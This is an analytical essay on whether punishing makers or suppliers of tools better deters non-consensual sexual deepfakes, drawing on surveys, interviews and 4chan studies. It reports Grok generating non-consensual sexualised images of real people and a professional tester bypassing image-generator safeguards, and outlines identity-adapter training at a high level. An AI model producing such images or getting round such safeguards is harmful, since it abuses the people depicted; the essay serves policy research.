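# Deterring non-consensual sexual deepfakes: punishing the people who make them or the people who share the tools

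## What are sexual deepfakes made with, and what would it mean to deter them?

A non-consensual sexual deepfake is a realistic intimate image or video, produced or altered with AI, of an identifiable person who did not agree to it. Most of the people depicted are women. The word "deepfake" goes back to 2017, when a Reddit user of that name uploaded pornographic videos with the faces of famous women swapped in. Researchers now call such images SNCII, AIG-NCII, NSII or SNEACI. Many avoid the term "deepfake pornography" because activists object that "pornography" falsely implies consent (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

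Lawmakers have mostly targeted the images and the people who post them. The computer scientists Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues suggested in *It Takes a Forum* (November 2026) that targeting the tools might deter more. Whether they are right depends on what the tools are, who shares them, and what "deter" means.

What it would mean to deter sexual deepfakes also depends on what makes them wrong. Posting one is clearly harmful, but it is harder to show that an image nobody else ever sees wrongs anyone. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, the philosopher Claire Benn (2025) argues that even an unshared image wrongs the person in it if she did not consent to it. Consent to sex does not include consent to being recorded, which is why secretly filming a couple having sex in a rented flat wrongs them. A sexual image needs separate consent because it is an image *of* someone. A doctored photograph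 is still an image of the woman in it, because she is recognisable and the picture derives from a real photograph of her. Turning her holiday snapshot into pornography therefore needs her consent, just as taking a pornographic photograph of her would.

Benn argues that privacy and defamation, the usual alternative explanations, do not fully explain what is wrong with making a sexual deepfake. Someone who starts from a public, clothed photograph has not intruded on anyone's actual private life. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, but people can object to a fake that shows nothing shameful. This is a moral argument, and Benn grants that privacy and defamation may be a better basis for some legal restrictions. Still, if the wrong is complete once the image exists, a law against sharing misses images that are never shared, and a fall in public posting does not necessarily mean a fall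 in abuse.

### Three routes to an image

Early face-swap programs required technical skill, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan. The easiest method today is a nudify app, which turns an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. Users typically pay with credits, need no expertise, and get the result within minutes. The apps' operators can't be expected to refuse requests, since making these images is their whole business. But they rely on other companies for customers and money. Ding and colleagues list app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors among the 11 kinds of technology that sustain these images.

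People can also make sexual deepfakes by misusing a general-purpose AI service, such as a chatbot that edits pictures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examines the best-known case, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. Making and spreading a fake used to mean finding a tool, supplying a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user can request the image in a public thread and Grok posts it there. The study collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok produced an image in some 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those 50,000 conversations ended in a sexualised image of a real person without consent. That figure misses images that had disappeared before the analysis. Nearly a quarter of the targets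 were private individuals. With a service like Grok, one company runs the model and can refuse any request.

The remaining way to make sexual deepfakes is with open models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) defines these as models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces. Once someone has the weights on a home computer, the developer no longer oversees how the model is used, and the user can leave out any filters a web service would apply.

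So a rule about sharing models and adapters mainly affects the open route. It does little about Grok, where the user doesn't have the model files, and it applies to nudify apps only if it also covers selling and advertising a service.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and adapters

People who use open models usually start with a base model, a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which had millions of downloads a month in early 2025. Someone may then train it further on chosen images to produce a fine-tuned model that is good at one kind of content. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of training a model on pictures of cows so that it generates better images of livestock. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a new file as large as the original.

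An adapter avoids that. The most common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised at Microsoft for language models and which hobbyists later took up for image generators. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Hu and colleagues guessed that the *change* a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix itself, simple enough for two thin matrices to express. Training therefore leaves the original matrix $W$ untouched and learns only a correction:

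$$W \;\to\; W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so a program can add the two entry by entry. The number $r$ is the largest rank the correction can have, and it is small. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16$, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many.

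In Hu and colleagues' example with the language model GPT-3, using an adapter cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapters and the base model they share took up 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies of the model. To switch tasks, a user subtracts one adapter's changes from the base model and adds another's.

An identity adapter reproduces one person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone can make one with as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

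For policy, the most important fact about adapters is their small size, which makes them easy to copy and quick to upload again. When a website deletes one, the copies that users have already downloaded still work. An adapter is also a list of numbers rather than a picture, so a law that mentions only images does not clearly cover it. These facts make adapters hard to target. But a single identity adapter can produce any number of images of the same woman, so removing it before many people have it could prevent far more abuse than removing any one image. Adapters do not work without a base model, but restricting base models would burden millions of people who use them lawfully. Identity adapters are a narrower target, though the file does not always reveal its purpose, since a likeness can be used for satire as well as abuse.

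### From request to posting

An invented case may help distinguish the roles. Mark asks on a forum for a sexual image of Julia, a former colleague, which makes him a requester. Nobody makes it for him, but another member, the teacher, sends him a written guide and answers his questions when he gets stuck. The guide links to a fine-tuned model that someone else, the supplier, built and gave away. A company that stores models for many hobbyists, the host, has the file on its servers. Mark downloads it, uses photographs from Julia's public profile to generate the image, and so becomes a maker. A week later he posts the image on a social network, where Julia's sister sees it.

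If Mark had been less patient, he might have clicked on an advertisement for a nudify app. The suppliers would then be the company behind the app and the forum member who posted the advertisement in return for free credits.

Mark is a requester one week and a maker the next, so the labels describe what people do, not fixed types of person. Medeiros and colleagues, who call the teacher an "educator", likewise apply their labels to posts. Lawmakers can target conduct at any point along this chain. An image offence is a crime of making, requesting, possessing, sharing or threatening to share the image itself. A tool offence is a crime or regulatory breach of making, supplying, advertising or seeking the means to make one. If Mark had asked the forum for a model instead of a picture, his request would have come under tool offences. By Medeiros and colleagues' reading, current US federal law holds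 only Mark, once he posts, and the social network accountable among the parties in this story. Several US states also punish "creation", but Ding and colleagues point out that the statutes do not clearly define who in the chain counts as a creator.

### Four effects under one name

If a government acts and the forum carries half as many images a month later, the drop could have several quite different causes, though most people would say the measure had deterred the makers.

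Mark may have stopped because he is afraid of arrest, even though he still has the files and could go on. This is deterrence in the strict sense, and the word should mean only this when comparing policies. It differs from what criminologists call incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping the offender in prison.

Or the host deleted the model before Mark found it. He fears nothing; he has lost the means.

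Or the model still exists, but the links are dead, the new copy is in a private group, and getting it to work would take a weekend. Mark gives up because of the added effort. Situational crime prevention, the branch of criminology that tries to change the circumstances of a crime rather than the criminal, distinguishes added effort from fear as a reason for giving up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists "control tools/weapons" under increasing effort, with restrictions on selling spray paint to juveniles as an example. It lists red light cameras and burglar alarms separately, under increasing risk.

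Or Mark simply went elsewhere, to another forum, another app or a closed chat group. That is displacement, and Julia is no better off.

Much of what people hope for from a tool offence is that it will make deepfakes harder to produce, rather than deter the makers themselves. The threat of punishment would deter people from supplying the tools or teaching others to use them, leaving makers with missing files or more work. This can fail if suppliers are not afraid or if makers do not need them. Fear and reduced access would also have different observable effects. Deleting files from a host cannot stop someone who already has everything on his hard drive, though fear of punishment can. The extra work should put off casual users first, and its effect may fade when someone writes a new guide.

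The evidence on displacement from ordinary crime is more encouraging than many people assume. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the review found displacement in 26% of 572 checks and its opposite, a fall in crime that spreads beyond the original target, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. Opportunists tend to stop, and committed offenders tend to look for something similar to what they know.

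How far this carries over is uncertain. Street offenders prefer places near the old one, and online, every forum is easy to reach. But switching tools can take skill. Someone who has only used a nudify app has a lot to learn before running an open model, and a teacher would matter there. The Center also warns that displacement can escape notice when offenders move to places that yield no data, and an encrypted chat group is such a place.

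### Certainty, severity and speed

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines the certainty of punishment as the probability of a legal sanction for someone who commits the crime, its severity as how onerous the sanction is, and its speed (he writes "immediacy") as the time between the crime and the sanction. He reads the research as showing that certainty deters more than severity does, and that the chance of getting caught is the most important part of certainty.

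Suppose, for illustration, that police identify one maker in 500, courts convict half of those identified, and the sentence is two years. A maker then faces a one in 1,000 chance of two years in prison. Doubling the sentence would raise the expected punishment by as much as doubling the number of makers police identify. If Nagin is right, identifying more makers would deter them more than the longer sentence would.

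The studies that Nagin trusts most generally point in that direction. In a randomised trial, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for felons who committed gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, since people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one, but the threatened sentence was 25 years or more. One explanation for the pattern is that arrest has consequences beyond the sentence, such as the contempt of family and friends or the loss of a job. Those consequences could matter a great deal to a man who knows his victim. The theory is less clear about the speed of punishment, since some offenders would rather get a prison term over with.

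It is unclear whether makers or suppliers are easier to catch. A man who makes images at home and shows nobody leaves the police very little to find. A supplier has to be visible to customers, so investigators can see him too, which is a fair argument for aiming at suppliers. But after finding an account, investigators still have to identify its owner, and arresting him is harder still if he lives in another country. Someone who teaches others to make deepfakes on an anonymous forum may run no greater risk of being caught than a maker does.

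### The claim under test

Medeiros and colleagues write that regulating the solicitation and distribution of resources may be a "more effective deterrent than targeting content alone". By resources they mean the models, adapters and apps that makers use, as well as the guides, file-sharing services and chat channels used to spread them. They infer this from their forum data, in which more than half of the named members who became makers during the study had dealt with a teacher beforehand. Because the comparison is with targeting content "alone", image offences would stay in place, and the question is whether adding tool offences would deter more than putting further pressure on images. They also doubt that any single measure would be enough.

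The claim would look strong if most newcomers who cannot get help never start, and if a few suppliers provide most of what makers use. The total number of deepfakes should also fall and stay down after a host or an app withdraws, even counting those made wherever people might have moved. Most importantly, suppliers would have to respond more to legal threats than makers do to penalties for the image.

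The case for targeting the people who share the tools would look weak if beginners manage without teachers, or if deleted files are back online within weeks. A shift from open models to nudify apps and chatbots would also weaken it, because that would suggest makers can do without the files. So would evidence that laws punishing makers reduce their number when police enforce them, since the poor record of such laws might then reflect a low risk of arrest rather than the wrong choice of target. A correlation between meeting a teacher and becoming a maker cannot establish that teachers cause people to become makers, because a man who has already decided to make deepfakes will look for a teacher.

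Measurement will be difficult throughout. Ideally, researchers would count people like Julia, but they can usually count only public posts, requests, downloads and visits. In those figures, a policy that drives makers into private groups can look like one that stops them.

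## Who makes sexual deepfakes, and why?

In surveys that ask directly, about 2% to 3% of adults say they have made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. Researchers have interviewed only a few of these people at length. Those interviewed range from a man taking revenge on an unfaithful partner to a professional tester of AI systems, and one policy might not deter them all.

### How many adults admit to it

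*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. In total, 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake since the age of 18. About 1.0% had made one, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one, with some people doing more than one of these. National rates ran from 0.3% in Belgium, or about five people in the sample, to 2.6% in the United States. Men were more than twice as likely as women to report making a sexual deepfake (1.5% against 0.6%), but the difference in sharing was not statistically significant.

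The question counted only deepfake videos. Respondents who reported an experience with a digitally altered image were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake, so someone who had put a photograph through a nudify app would not have counted. Broader questions produce much higher figures. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK in which around 8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image.

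A newer survey did include photographs. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US, and 3.2% reported making, sharing or threatening to share an AI-made sexual image without consent. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that the question on sharing was about how many times, since turning 18, respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission.

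The increase from 1.8% to 3.2% is not clear evidence of growth, because the two surveys differ in their questions, panels and countries. The American rate was 2.6% in both, even though the later question covered more. Australia's rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. Britain, with 6.1%, was only in the later survey. Some offenders will have kept quiet, but careless answers could also inflate the rates because the behaviour is so rare. If one respondent in a hundred ticked boxes at random, those people could account for a good part of the total.

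In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake of them, close to the 1.8% who admitted offending. But one rate can change without the other, because one man can make images of fifty women, and victims can't report images they don't know about.

### Pupils, classmates and teachers

The figures for teenagers are harder to use. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI-made sexual imagery, which it defined to include fictional characters and pictures of the teenagers themselves. Nearly one in five had made some or knew someone who had, according to Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*. This is not an offending rate, because a single boy who makes deepfakes could lead everyone in his class to answer yes.

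In a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, 2% of young people said they had made deepfake nudes of others (Education Week, 2025). Of these makers, 74% had targeted women and more than half had shared the images with friends or people at school. Over 30% had depicted minors, so the much stricter law on child abuse material applies to them. Thorn (2025) warns that stigma may lead to under-reporting and that some results for small subgroups are only a starting point for research.

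Estimates of how many teenagers have been victims vary so much that they cannot all be right. In one US survey, covered by The Jerusalem Post in April 2026, 36.3% of teenagers said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them. Yet according to Common Sense Media's July 2026 announcement of its survey, under a quarter had seen such material of themselves *or anyone they knew*.

Schools provide better evidence that pupils do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that schools have reported pupils using nudify apps on their peers, mostly girls. In South Korea, pupils have also targeted teachers. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in the country, describes a pupil who opened a social media account in a teacher's name and posted sexual deepfakes and invented messages there. The pupil used family photographs from the teacher's wedding.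 Another teacher found deepfakes of herself on the phone of a pupil who had secretly taken photographs up other teachers' skirts.

These pupils had access to cheap tools. Reported prices in South Korea started at about 2,000 won an image, less than two US dollars, so a teenager could afford to try making one out of curiosity and then do it again. One Telegram room with over 220,000 participants offered a bot that returned an image within seven seconds. We cannot infer from the room's size how many participants were pupils, or how many made anything.

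### Curiosity, jokes and revenge

Hedrih reports that in the 2026 survey, people who had made deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or to show off. Those who had shared them mostly said they did it for fun or as a joke. However, 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers were motivated by financial gain. These percentages are rough because the national rates imply that only around 300 respondents had offended.

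The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. Sharers reported images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%), which is surprising because most of the fakes that researchers find in public show women. Careless answers may explain part of this. Many images of men may also circulate as jokes in private chats, where researchers do not see them.

Flynn and colleagues' interviews give some support to that explanation. In June 2024 they spoke to ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and to 15 victims. A recruitment company found both groups in its database of people willing to take part in research. Eight of the ten offenders were men, and their average age was 37. One, called Luca in the study, had made fake pictures and videos of male friends having sex with men, for stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Another had targeted a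 friend whom their group of friends was already teasing for "acting a bit gay".

In these groups the maker earned admiration. Louis, who had also shared real intimate pictures of women, said his friends treated the real pictures as trophies but praised the fakes for how well they were made. *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing*, a synthesis of research on people who share real images, also describes this sharing as primarily a form of male bonding, in the view of Nygård, Nysæter and colleagues (2025).

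Revenge appeared as a motive only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. Eugene set up dating profiles in the name of an ex-partner who had cheated on him, and gave anyone who got in touch access to fake nudes. After his relationship with an employee ended, Jesse sent sexual deepfakes of her to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. He knew it would hurt her and described himself as "out of control" with anger.

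Several people also mentioned curiosity, especially those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One described a "little God like buzz" at seeing what he could create. But curiosity was seldom the only motive, and all ten shared what they made. Only victims mentioned money. Four said people they had met online threatened to send fakes to their friends unless they paid.

The tools that Flynn and colleagues describe were all ready-made. Luca searched for a website and put a picture in. Others used nudify apps, or video software that a friend subscribed to. The makers also partly blamed the technology for making it so easy. Criminologists call such excuses techniques of neutralisation. People who know a rule use them to persuade themselves that breaking it was all right in their case. Eugene thought his ex deserved it. Jesse called his images "art". Deon belonged to an online group in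 which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her account on a subscription site. A couple of members objected, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself.

Seven of the ten had also abused real intimate images. At least these seven would still have had a way to hurt or humiliate someone if they had lost access to deepfake tools.

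### Makers with technical skill

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who create sexual content with AI, much of it erotic stories, role-play and pictures of invented characters. Three said they had also made sexual images of real people without consent.

One participant, with a background in computer science and graphic design, had used nudify apps and trained an identity adapter on a celebrity. This person was bored with pornography, noticed that nobody had published an adapter of her, and posted one on a public forum as a contribution to the community. A second, a freelance programmer who used adapters and face-swapping together, had trained an adapter for a paying client. The client supplied a folder of photographs of someone the programmer did not know, and the programmer never followed up on what happened to the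 file. The third, who tests AI models for weaknesses professionally, had bypassed the safeguards of general-purpose image generators to make sexual images of a celebrity and a famous politician, partly out of curiosity.

Mink and colleagues list sexual gratification among the motives, but their clearest example is second-hand. One interviewee described a friend who trained a model on pictures of people he knew and made anime-style sexual images of them, as the "next best thing" to a relationship with a crush. The interviewee defended this by saying that the pictures were cartoons and that what people look at in private affects nobody else. The professional tester said that posting the images warned the public about unsafe models, but the posts usually gave only the model's name. None of the three said they wanted to hurt anyone or talked about harm to the people in the images.

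Most of the 28 came from an online community that bans sexual images of real people made without their consent, so three in 28 does not estimate how common making such images is in any wider group. The sample leaves out people who spend their time in communities devoted to these images, and most casual users of nudify apps. Members who had broken the rule had good reason to hide it, and none of the three had mentioned it in the screening survey. The sample also leans towards people with skill and time, since 11 had coded before and eight worked in the tech industry. The interviews do show that a community's ban did not keep makers out, and that the same technical knowledge is used for both lawful and abusive purposes.

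The interviews also provide some evidence of demand. Two interviewees had refused commissions for images of real people, including a request for sexual pictures of the client's own relative. One of them ran a service for generating sexual images and said customers most often requested a feature for undressing people in uploaded photographs.

### Did they expect to be caught?

There is little evidence on what makers believe about the law or their chances of getting caught. Flynn and colleagues asked offenders whether they had known that police could charge them, but their article reports only what people did and why, which leaves a few clues. Eugene avoided photographs "that could be traced to me", so he had at least considered that he might be discovered. The professional tester gave the interviewers the address of a public account with the images on it, which suggests he was not afraid of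 being caught. The researchers reported the content to the platform. The graphic designer admitted making deepfakes, then took it back as soon as the interviewer asked about personal boundaries, perhaps out of shame or fear of the law.

None of Flynn and colleagues' ten offenders had faced any legal sanction. One offender's ex-partner had threatened to go to the police but did not. Three of the 15 victims had tried to report to the police, who took no action. One was told to change her phone number and another to delete the photo. Flynn and colleagues think that the lack of punishment encourages people to take part who otherwise would not. That is plausible, but they had no punished offenders for comparison, and they recruited from a database of research volunteers, which is unlikely to include people in prison.

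People fear arrest partly because their friends and family would disapprove, but some makers of sexual deepfakes may not expect much disapproval. Turner reports in *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds* that, in a survey of 1,700 people commissioned by British police, one in four saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent or felt neutral about it. Still, in a 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, the typical respondent in all ten countries strongly disagreed that people should not get upset about a deepfake of themselves. A man whose friends approve of his deepfakes may therefore badly misjudge how everyone else would react.

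### Five kinds of maker

The surveys and interviews suggest at least five kinds of maker, who might respond differently to punishment for making deepfakes and to restrictions on the tools. The evidence that each kind exists is fairly good for some and weak for others. Predictions of how they would respond are nearly all inference, because none of these studies followed makers through a change in the law or in the availability of the tools. The surveys also don't show how many makers belong to each kind, and one person can fit several.

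There is decent evidence that some people make sexual deepfakes by using an app on impulse. Experimenting with the technology is among the most common motives in the 2026 survey, and several of the Australian offenders described how quickly they had found a tool and used it. Nobody measured how long they had thought about it, so it is a guess that they acted on impulse. If they did, removing apps and their advertisements should work well, because someone acting on a whim is unlikely to turn to open models instead. A criminal penalty can deter such people only if they think of it at the time. Flynn and colleagues suggest warnings in search results and advertisements, which would at least reach them at that moment.

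Reports from schools are solid evidence that some adolescents make sexual deepfakes and share them with their peers. The evidence that people do this for their friends' approval comes mostly from adult men's recollections, so applying it to 15-year-olds is a reasonable inference. A pupil who shows fakes around a school runs a real risk of being caught, because the audience knows both him and the victim. Quick and predictable school discipline might therefore deter him more than a severe criminal sentence he has never heard of. Removing cheap apps should also help, but one classmate with a working tool can supply everyone else.

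The description of the skilled hobbyist is based on only three people who talked to Mink and colleagues, and the friend of a fourth. Mink and colleagues expect removing nudify apps to be less effective against people with these skills, which seems right. The graphic designer's case is a problem for any policy of restricting supply, because the designer made an adapter when none was available. But the designer also became a supplier by posting it. A ban on sharing adapters would apply to that act and would take away the recognition that came with it. It is unknown whether someone like this would then keep making images in private.

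The survey and the interviews both indicate that some perpetrators are pursuing a grudge, and victims' accounts agree. Restricting AI tools would probably have the least effect on this kind of perpetrator, because he wants to hurt a particular person and has other ways to do it. In the 2026 survey, 1.4% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share altered sexual images without using AI, and 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. But his victim can often guess who he is, so police who took her report seriously would have a suspect. Eugene's care about traceable photographs suggests that a credible risk of arrest might have influenced him, although Jesse's account of his rage suggests that such a risk might not always deter someone with a grudge.

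Researchers have studied individual sellers the least. The freelance programmer was the only person in these interviews who described taking money to help make such images, and the survey's figures for financial gain may include extortion as well as sales. But there is a market. In the 2023 survey, 0.5% of adults said they had paid someone to make a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person, almost as many as the 0.6% who said they had made one themselves. A seller who cares only about income should stop when the risk of prosecution or the loss of payment services outweighs the profit. His customers would then have to find another seller or learn to make the images themselves. The programmer treated the commission as ordinary freelance work, and a clear tool offence would at least have made that view harder to hold.

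## Do people learn to make them from those who share models and guides?

Threatening teachers and suppliers with punishment can reduce the number of makers only if newcomers need their help. The best evidence comes from Medeiros and colleagues, who found that many new makers on one forum had earlier contact with a teacher. Their data cannot show whether those people would have learned without help, and many other makers never use such a forum.

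### Sorting 282,154 comments into roles

Medeiros and colleagues followed a single 4chan discussion about sexual deepfakes. Members start a new thread whenever the old one reaches the site's limit, so the discussion spanned 813 threads and 282,154 comments between June 9 and November 21, 2025. For the same period, the researchers also collected 78,308 posts and comments by 17,386 accounts in six Reddit communities about AI-made sexual content. They used only the text and did not look at the images.

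Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Comments that answered a request for a guide were labelled "teacher", and those that shared a generated image were labelled "maker". A comment could have several labels. The team then trained a classifier on these examples to label the rest. They used keywords to find mentions of particular tools, because a program's name is easier to recognise than a writer's intention.

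They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the comments deserving a label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On 200 comments outside the training set, the classifier scored 0.85 out of 1 for roles, such as teacher or maker, and 0.68 for actions, such as requesting or responding. If precision and recall for actions were both 0.68, about a third of the action labels it assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about a third of the actions it should find.

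These scores are averages over many labels, so they don't show how well the classifier recognised teachers. It had only 47 examples of teaching to learn from, and a random sample of 200 comments would contain only two or three. The classifier found 3,659 teaching comments, 1.3% of the total. Because the label is so rare, even a small error rate could distort the count. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the other comments as teaching, about 2,800 of the 3,659 would be mistakes. The researchers report that most errors were missed labels, in which case the real number would be higher.

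### What members asked for and what they got

Most requests were for someone else to make the image. The classifier found 17,702 requests for a finished image, more than three times the 4,975 requests for a resource. Among the requests for resources, 75% were for things people need to generate images themselves, such as models, adapters and prompts.

Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for an image, of which only 62 (0.4%) received a reply that shared an image or a resource. The researchers suggest that disappointed requesters may go to a teacher or a nudify app instead.

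The 0.4% is probably too low. It depends on the less accurate set of labels, and it misses makers who post the image without replying directly to the request. The researchers also say that most months had about three fulfilled requests out of 100 to 200, which is hard to reconcile with 17,702 requests in under six months.

A different method gives a much higher figure. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang studied 4chan's board for adult requests between January 27 and March 8, 2026. The discussion that Medeiros and colleagues followed had moved there in November, so some of the members may be the same. Using face recognition, Cui, Wu and Zhang found a sexual fake of the requested person in the same thread for 3,814 of 16,876 requests, or 22.6%. This method can count images posted for another reason, and it misses fakes in which the face is unclear. The board is also meant for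 requests, so makers may go there to answer them. Still, if a fifth of requests succeed, requesters have less reason to learn to make the images themselves.

Those who do want to learn can start without talking to anyone, because members post links to the same guides at the top of each new thread. The guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined contained instructions and led to 156 identity adapters, all of famous women. When one member asked how to make sexual images of people he knew in real life, another, who said he had made an adapter of every girl he knew, referred him to the guide.

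The most prominent teachers also make images. Each of the ten named users whose comments drew the most engagement had posted at least one teaching comment and dozens or more generated images. Together they wrote 290 teaching comments and 2,969 comments sharing images. Since sharing such images is already a crime in the United States, a tool offence would add little against an American in this group. It would matter more for people who teach but never post images, though the study does not report how many there are.

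### Does contact with a teacher make a difference?

More than 95% of the 4chan comments are anonymous, and nobody can tell which come from the same person. Medeiros and colleagues could therefore track how people's roles changed only for the 391 users who posted under a name. These users wrote 12,069 comments, about 4% of the total.

At some point, 172 of the 391 shared generated images, 101 of them in their first comment in the data. The other 71 began in another role and shared an image later, and the researchers count them as people who became makers. Forty of these 71 (56.3%) had interacted with a teacher beforehand.

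The other 219 named users never shared an image. The study does not report what percentage of them had contact with a teacher, so the 56.3% cannot show whether contact made a difference. If most of the forum's regulars eventually talk to teachers, most new makers will have done so too, even if the teachers have no influence.

An odds ratio makes the problem concrete. Among the 71 new makers, the odds of having had contact were 40 to 31, or about 1.3. Dividing this by the odds among the 219 gives the odds ratio, where 1 means no association and a higher number means that contact was more common among those who became makers. The result depends entirely on the missing figure:

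| Assumed share of the 219 with contact | With contact | Without contact | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 175 | 5.1 |
| 56% | 123 | 96 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 153 | 66 | 0.6 |

If 20% is right, the association is strong, because 40 of the 84 people who had contact became makers (48%), compared with 31 of the 206 who had none (15%). If teaching explained the whole difference, then without any teachers about 44 of these 290 people would have become makers instead of 71, a fall of nearly 40%. That would be a good reason to target teachers. If 56% is right, removing them might achieve nothing. Medeiros and colleagues already have the data to calculate the missing figure, and doing so would be the easiest way to improve the evidence.

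A high odds ratio would still not prove that teachers create makers, because people who post a lot are more likely both to meet a teacher and to share an image at some point. Suppose each reply has a 1.3% chance of going to a teaching comment. The chance that a user has had contact with a teacher is then 12% after ten replies and 54% after 60. Activity on the forum varies at least this much, since ten users wrote about two-thirds of all the named comments and the other 381 averaged about 11 each. A fair comparison would match new makers with other users who had written as many comments by that point.

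Some of the 71 may also have been making deepfakes already. Names are optional on 4chan, so a man could post images anonymously for a year, adopt a name, ask a technical question and then post an image under that name. In the data, he would look like someone who had learned from a teacher. So would any experienced makers who may have moved to 4chan after Civitai, a large repository of user-trained models, banned likenesses of real people in May 2025.

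Even the exchange that Medeiros and colleagues present as representative is ambiguous. A user asks for help training an adapter and for a copy of a guide he evidently knows about. A teacher sends him a tutorial and a saved copy of the guide, and the user later posts his first image. The teacher probably saved him time, but the user had chosen his method before he asked, so he might well have found another copy.

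However, anyone who quietly followed the guide at the top of the thread would count as having had no contact, so some of the 31 apparently untaught makers may have depended on a teacher's work as much as the other 40 did.

### Is 56.3% a lower bound?

The share of makers who had contact with a teacher before their first image could be above or below 56.3%. Medeiros and colleagues write that this figure may be a lower bound, because they could not observe how the 101 people who were already makers in June had started. But those people are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The share among all 172 makers would be 23% if none of the 101 had contact with a teacher first, and 82% if all of them did. The lower-bound reasoning does hold for the number of people who became makers, which must be at least 71 if the labels are right.

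Classifier errors can also push the figure either way. The share will be too low if the classifier misses teaching comments. It can be too high if the classifier misses someone's first image, because he may then seem to have learned from a teacher he met only afterwards. The sample is small, at 71 people. Even if they were a random sample of new makers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 67%.

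### From teaching to the law

Even if teachers do turn newcomers into makers, a tool offence would work only if it made teachers stop and newcomers did not find the same help elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues observed no legal action against a teacher, so they cannot test either condition with their data, and their claim about deterrence remains a hypothesis.

About 90% of the teaching comments were anonymous, which makes a threat to punish their writers less credible, though police can sometimes identify people when researchers cannot. One comment hints that a supplier worried about the law. A member said that an admired maker of adapters shared them only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, because he was American. This account is second-hand and concerns only one man, but if it is true, the law changed how he supplied the files without stopping him.

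### Teaching and status elsewhere on 4chan

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang also found people passing on skills. They identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five sexual deepfakes in 41 days, and 17 of them gave practical advice in the threads, for example on hardware or training adapters. The researchers conclude that these users are cultivating new makers, who would keep the community going if they left. They may be right, but the study did not follow anyone who received the advice, so it doesn't show whether people learned to make deepfakes from it.

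Thorough instruction was also rare on this board. The researchers found only two links to complete guides in 3,661 threads. One was a general tutorial for a video model that did not deal with sexual images, though a reader could use it to make them. A law against guides to making sexual deepfakes would probably not cover that tutorial. Some of the 61 also advertised paid commissions on private platforms. People who sell images have a reason not to train their customers, which may partly explain why most of the 61 did not teach.

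People may also start making images because they want the admiration that makers get. *High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) analysed 7,616 posts from 4chan for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and online harm. Members called makers "wizards" or "wiz" 777 times, and some requesters offered "praise and adoration" in return for images. Oehmig found the posts by searching for words such as "nudify", so they do not show how common this is on 4chan generally. The analysis also did not track individuals, so it cannot show whether admiration led anyone to start making images.

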